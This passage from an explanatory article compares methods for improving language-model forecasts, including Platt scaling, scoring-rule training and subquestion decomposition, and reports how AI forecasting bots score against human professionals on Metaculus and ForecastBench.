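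The complete system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of human superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it was slightly less accurate than the market price, but averaging its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. These results don't isolate the contribution of the system's subquestions.

### Better calibration without subquestions

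If the main benefit of subquestions is better calibration, there are cheaper ways to get it. The last step of Bridgewater's system is Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability through its odds:

corrected odds = c × (original odds)^a

The number a makes forecasts more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if below 1, while c raises or lowers all the forecasts. If a is the square root of 3 and c is 1, a forecast of 60% becomes 67% and 20% becomes 8%. The formula never changes the order of the forecasts, so it can improve calibration but not how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones.

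Alur and colleagues wanted more extreme forecasts because they found that models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. But a fixed correction can be wrong for another system. When Yuan and colleagues applied the formula with the square root of 3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Making forecasts more extreme also does not correct a bias toward Yes. Correcting that bias requires a value of c below 1.

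*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore fits both numbers to past forecasts with known outcomes. For ForecastBench, which draws its questions from nine sources, it also allows a different upward or downward adjustment for each source. According to the paper, its estimates of the benefit may be too high, because other forecasts of the same question could remain in the data used for fitting.

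Training can improve calibration too. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions and tested it on 965 others. The model received only news from before a cutoff date, reasoned freely and gave a probability, and its reward was its score once the outcome was known. There was no subquestion step:

| Reward in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Average length in tokens |
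|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |

Training improved the models' calibration and, to a lesser extent, their ability to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't. The model trained with the log-score reward became the best calibrated while writing about a third less than before training, so better calibration doesn't require longer reasoning. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often, which suits a set where only 28.5% of the events happened.

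The 0.021 reduction in Brier score is more than twice the reduction in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, but the two are not directly comparable because GPT-OSS-120B started from a worse score than Gemini 3 Pro and had more room to improve. Turtel and colleagues did not test whether subquestions would help a model that already has this training. Subquestions should add little for such a model if they work mainly by correcting a general bias, but they should still help if they bring in facts that the model would otherwise miss.

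### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as leading human forecasters. Metaculus runs a regular tournament for forecasting bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions automatically. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score in each season, where zero would mean a tie:

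| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The Pros still did better individually, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

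The results on ForecastBench are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Alur and colleagues caution that the benchmark includes questions of little practical importance, such as the ratings of professional chess players.

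Many of these bots generate subquestions. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus surveyed the bot builders and compared their methods with their bots' scores. Bots that generated and researched subquestions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.24 across 41 bots. This could easily be chance (p = 0.129), especially since Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found no significant correlation with score for any of them.

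The score correlated more strongly with checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34) and with using a formula to make forecasts more extreme (−0.30). Explicitly estimating base rates had almost no correlation with the score (0.02), although base rates had been among the more promising ideas in Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts. By 2026, a good model may look up base rates whether or not anyone tells it to.

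The survey cannot show that subquestions caused the higher scores. Bots whose makers had spent more hours on them also did better (0.32), and makers with more time were probably more likely to add both a subquestion step and many other improvements.
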